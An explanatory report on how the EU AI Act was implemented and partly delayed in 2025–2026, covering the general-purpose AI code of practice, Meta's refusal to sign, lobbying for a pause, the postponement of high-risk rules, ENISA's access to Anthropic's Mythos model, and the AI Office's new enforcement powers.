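Scott and colleagues expected the winner of the contest to dominate Western rules for AI, and thought those rules would be "almost impossible to rewrite" once set. The EU's rules proved easier to change than they expected, as the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025.

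## Bloomberg reporting on enforcement and the pressure to delay

The December 2023 deal left many details of the rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and Bloomberg covered it that day in "EU Rolls Out AI Code With Broad Copyright, Transparency Rules". Currier (2025) lists the article on an ethics blog, and ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance* quotes Bloomberg's coverage at some length, but neither names the reporter. Volpicelli was covering European technology for Bloomberg at the time and may well have written the article, though no openly available copy confirms it.

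### The code's three chapters

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They finished about two months after their May deadline. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the final version, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

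The transparency chapter deals mainly with documentation. Developers who sign agree to describe their models' features so that companies building products on those models understand them.

Five measures cover copyright. One commits developers to "identify and comply with rights reservations" when they collect text and images from the web, which means leaving out works whose owners have objected. ETCentric's summary that the code bans training on unauthorised material is probably too broad, since this measure applies only if the owner has objected. Developers must also keep their web crawlers away from sites known for publishing pirated works, and the EU will maintain a list of these sites, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

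The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced systems, as AP's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025) explains. Under the Act, these are the models with systemic risk.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in their own way, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Bloomberg reported that the Commission argued signatories would gain "increased legal certainty". Signatories can follow a list of measures the Commission already knows, while other developers have to design their own methods and persuade officials to accept them.

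The legal duties behind the code began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Bloomberg noted that until then, national courts, whose technical expertise varies, would enforce them. Models already on the market got a two-year grace period, according to *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

IAPP reports that industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society groups and safety advocates thought the experts who drafted it had given in too often to technology companies. Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, was among those urging the Commission not to let the code weaken the law.

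### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The publicly readable part of that article has no byline. Euronews reported that Meta had previously accused the Commission of stifling innovation through its work on general-purpose models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also complained that earlier drafts went further than the Act.

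Kaplan did not say which measures he considered excessive in the remarks that Bloomberg and Euronews quoted, so it is hard to judge whether he was right. A voluntary code cannot add legal duties. By refusing to sign, Meta avoided the code's specific commitments, but it still had to comply with the law and could show compliance by other means. Kaplan's objection is stronger if the Commission comes to treat the code as the normal standard for everyone, because a company that rejected a measure would then have to explain why its own approach was as good.

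The Commission later set up a taskforce of signatories to help put the code into practice, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). This gave signatories a forum for discussing how to apply the code, in addition to the promised legal certainty.

### The campaign for a pause

Companies were also trying to delay the Act itself. Searches found no freely available article by Volpicelli on that campaign, so this account relies on other reporters and legal commentary.

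Governments raised the idea formally before the code came out. At a ministerial meeting in early June 2025, Poland suggested a pause and Czechia proposed a two-year delay. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that Germany was open to an extension, while Spain warned that simplifying the rules must not turn into deregulation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said that standards and guidelines had to be ready before the rules they supported took effect. She did not rule out postponing parts of the law if they were not ready.

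In July, companies including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year pause. Mistral had earlier been content with the final Act. According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, the signatories argued that the EU's complex digital rules would make it hard for companies to use AI on a large scale. They also wanted enforcement to wait for practical standards.

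The missing standards were the best argument for delay. A company has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Those requirements are general, and technical standards turn them into things an engineer can test. Without the standards, a company could spend heavily on tests and documents and later learn they were the wrong ones. But this was an argument for delaying only the high-risk rules. Developers of general-purpose models had the code of practice from July 2025.

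Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential 2024 report on Europe's economy, wanted a pause for a different reason. He said in September 2025 that the EU should first assess the law's possible "drawbacks" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). A pause would also have delayed some of the evidence he wanted. Some drawbacks, such as the cost of preparing to comply, appear before a law applies, but others are hard to measure until companies have to follow it.

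Silicon Continent sympathised with Draghi but argued that delay was too small a remedy, because the Commission's simplification bills extended deadlines and cut reporting without changing the substance of the laws. It also warned that Europe was falling further behind in AI development. The EU AI Act Newsletter carries the reply that the Act can hardly explain much of Europe's lag when many of its provisions have not yet taken effect. Companies may still invest less because of rules they expect, but that effect is hard to separate from other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

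### What a delay costs

Opponents of the delay worried that job applicants, borrowers and other people whom high-risk systems are used to assess would wait longer for the Act's protection, and that for some systems it might never come. Soares (2026) points out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the high-risk rules are not retroactive. For example, recruitment software first sold in autumn 2027 would have come under the rules with the original deadline of August 2026, but could stay outside them permanently with a deadline of December 2027.

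This is a stronger objection than the wait alone, because the effect won't end when the new deadline arrives. It also gives companies a reason to release products before then. Older laws, including those on discrimination, would still apply to such software.

Another objection was that the EU was rewarding lobbying. The Conversation's *EU Proposal to Delay Parts of Its AI Act* (2025) presents the delay as a shift away from fairness and towards the interests of large technology companies, under pressure from those companies and from abroad. Bertuzzi had reported in June that pressure was mounting from the US government, which wanted lighter regulation. That pressure is well documented, but its effect is uncertain. European governments and manufacturers also wanted more time, and the late standards would have caused problems even if no American company had complained.

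### From refusal to postponement

The Commission kept to its timetable in July 2025. On 22 September, six days after Draghi's speech, Yvo Volman, a director at the Commission, told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", Euronews reported. His wording did not rule out a partial delay, and the Commission proposed one less than two months later.

This was the Digital Omnibus on AI of 19 November 2025. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) quotes the Commission's defence that "simplification is not deregulation". The proposal linked the high-risk deadlines to the availability of standards and guidance. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure* reports that the proposal also gave companies more time to meet some transparency requirements, especially for generative AI and deepfakes, but kept the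 existing bans.

Linking the deadlines to standards addressed the companies' main complaint but made planning harder, because companies could not know when the standards would be ready. In *EU AI Act delays and changes*, Bertuzzi (2025) listed the proposal's problems, including unclear deadlines, enforcement gaps and mismatched requirements. He also noted that lawmakers had little time. If they did not adopt the amendments before August 2026, the original high-risk rules would take effect on schedule.

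The Commission then added to the uncertainty. Simmons & Simmons reported that by February 2026 the Commission had missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. This strengthened the case for delay, but it also meant that the people the rules protect would wait longer partly because the Commission was late.

Parliament and the Council soon agreed on the main point, that the high-risk deadlines should move to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They disagreed about products that other EU laws already regulate. A medical device that contains AI, for instance, has to meet both the medical device rules and the AI Act. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that talks on this overlap began on 28 April 2026 and broke up after 12 hours.

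The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a new mechanism that lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law gives equal or better protection. This looks like the compromise on the overlap, so some of the dispute will return when the Commission decides which product laws qualify. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) attributes the delay to companies' need to prepare and the missing technical standards. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* similarly describes a law built on fundamental rights meeting institutional and economic realities.

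Parliament and the governments still had to adopt the agreement formally. They evidently did so, because the Commission's public guide now includes a ban that later amendments added, and FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* treats the postponement as settled. The dates changed as follows:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
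| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2027 | August 2028 |

The companies had asked for a two-year delay. They got 16 months for the listed uses and roughly a year for products, but no delay to the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

### Mythos and the EU's cybersecurity agency

On 1 June, three weeks after the agreement, Volpicelli (2026) reported in *Anthropic to give EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos* that the American AI company Anthropic would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing. This programme lets selected organisations test Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, before its wider release. The EU had wanted to use the model but could not obtain it, while American authorities, some American banks and Britain's AI Security Institute already had access.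 Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) notes that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get it.

People familiar with the private discussions, who asked for anonymity, told Volpicelli that Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco the previous Thursday, after weeks of fruitless contact, and that Anthropic had given its answer over the weekend. A Commission spokesperson said only that the discussions were progressing, and Anthropic declined to comment.

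Later reports supported the main claim, but much remained to be done. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* confirms the offer and dates the San Francisco meeting to 29 May. But the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an ENISA official said the agency did not yet have access. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* also describes the timing and conditions as undecided.

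It is unclear whether ENISA got access to the model soon afterwards. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, reports that the EU negotiated an agreement in early June. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* (2026), a weaker source, reports that the two sides were still negotiating in San Francisco on 18 June, days after new American export controls restricted foreign access to Mythos. Both may be right, since an agreement in principle would have left the practical terms to settle. If Leodex is right about the controls, Anthropic's consent was no longer enough for ENISA to get access.

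The AI Act gave the Commission little leverage here. The Commission's powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them did not begin until August. Those powers are also meant for checking whether a developer obeys the law, whereas Glasswing's participants use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have similar tools.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

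On 3 June, two days after the Mythos story, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which also deals with Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Searches found no openly readable article by Volpicelli on the proposal, so the details come from other sources.

The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) puts the required investment at about €200 billion, most of it private. Projects that meet sustainability criteria would get simpler permits and priority grid connections. The Commission also aims to reduce the risks of relying on non-European cloud and AI services.

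To that end, the proposal would favour providers under European ownership and control for the most sensitive work. CCIA, an industry group backed by large cloud companies, called this discriminatory and unworkable, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*. CCIA's backers would lose business under the plan, but it is fair to ask whether the plan is workable, because European providers would need enough capacity to replace the foreign ones. More data centres would not have given ENISA access to Mythos either. They could help European developers train competing models, but only after years of construction.

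### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it recalled. In *EU AI Act's Next Phase Puts Pressure on Big Tech*, Rossi gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Developers outside Europe face the same fines if they target the EU market.

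Rossi's August account describes what the AI Office may do but does not mention any penalty it has imposed. Doubts about the EU's ability to control AI continued, and in September Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) contrasted them with a pledge by von der Leyen.

Most of the Act's bans already apply, but the main duties for high-risk systems are a year or more away. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for now the AI Office's new powers matter most for newer models.
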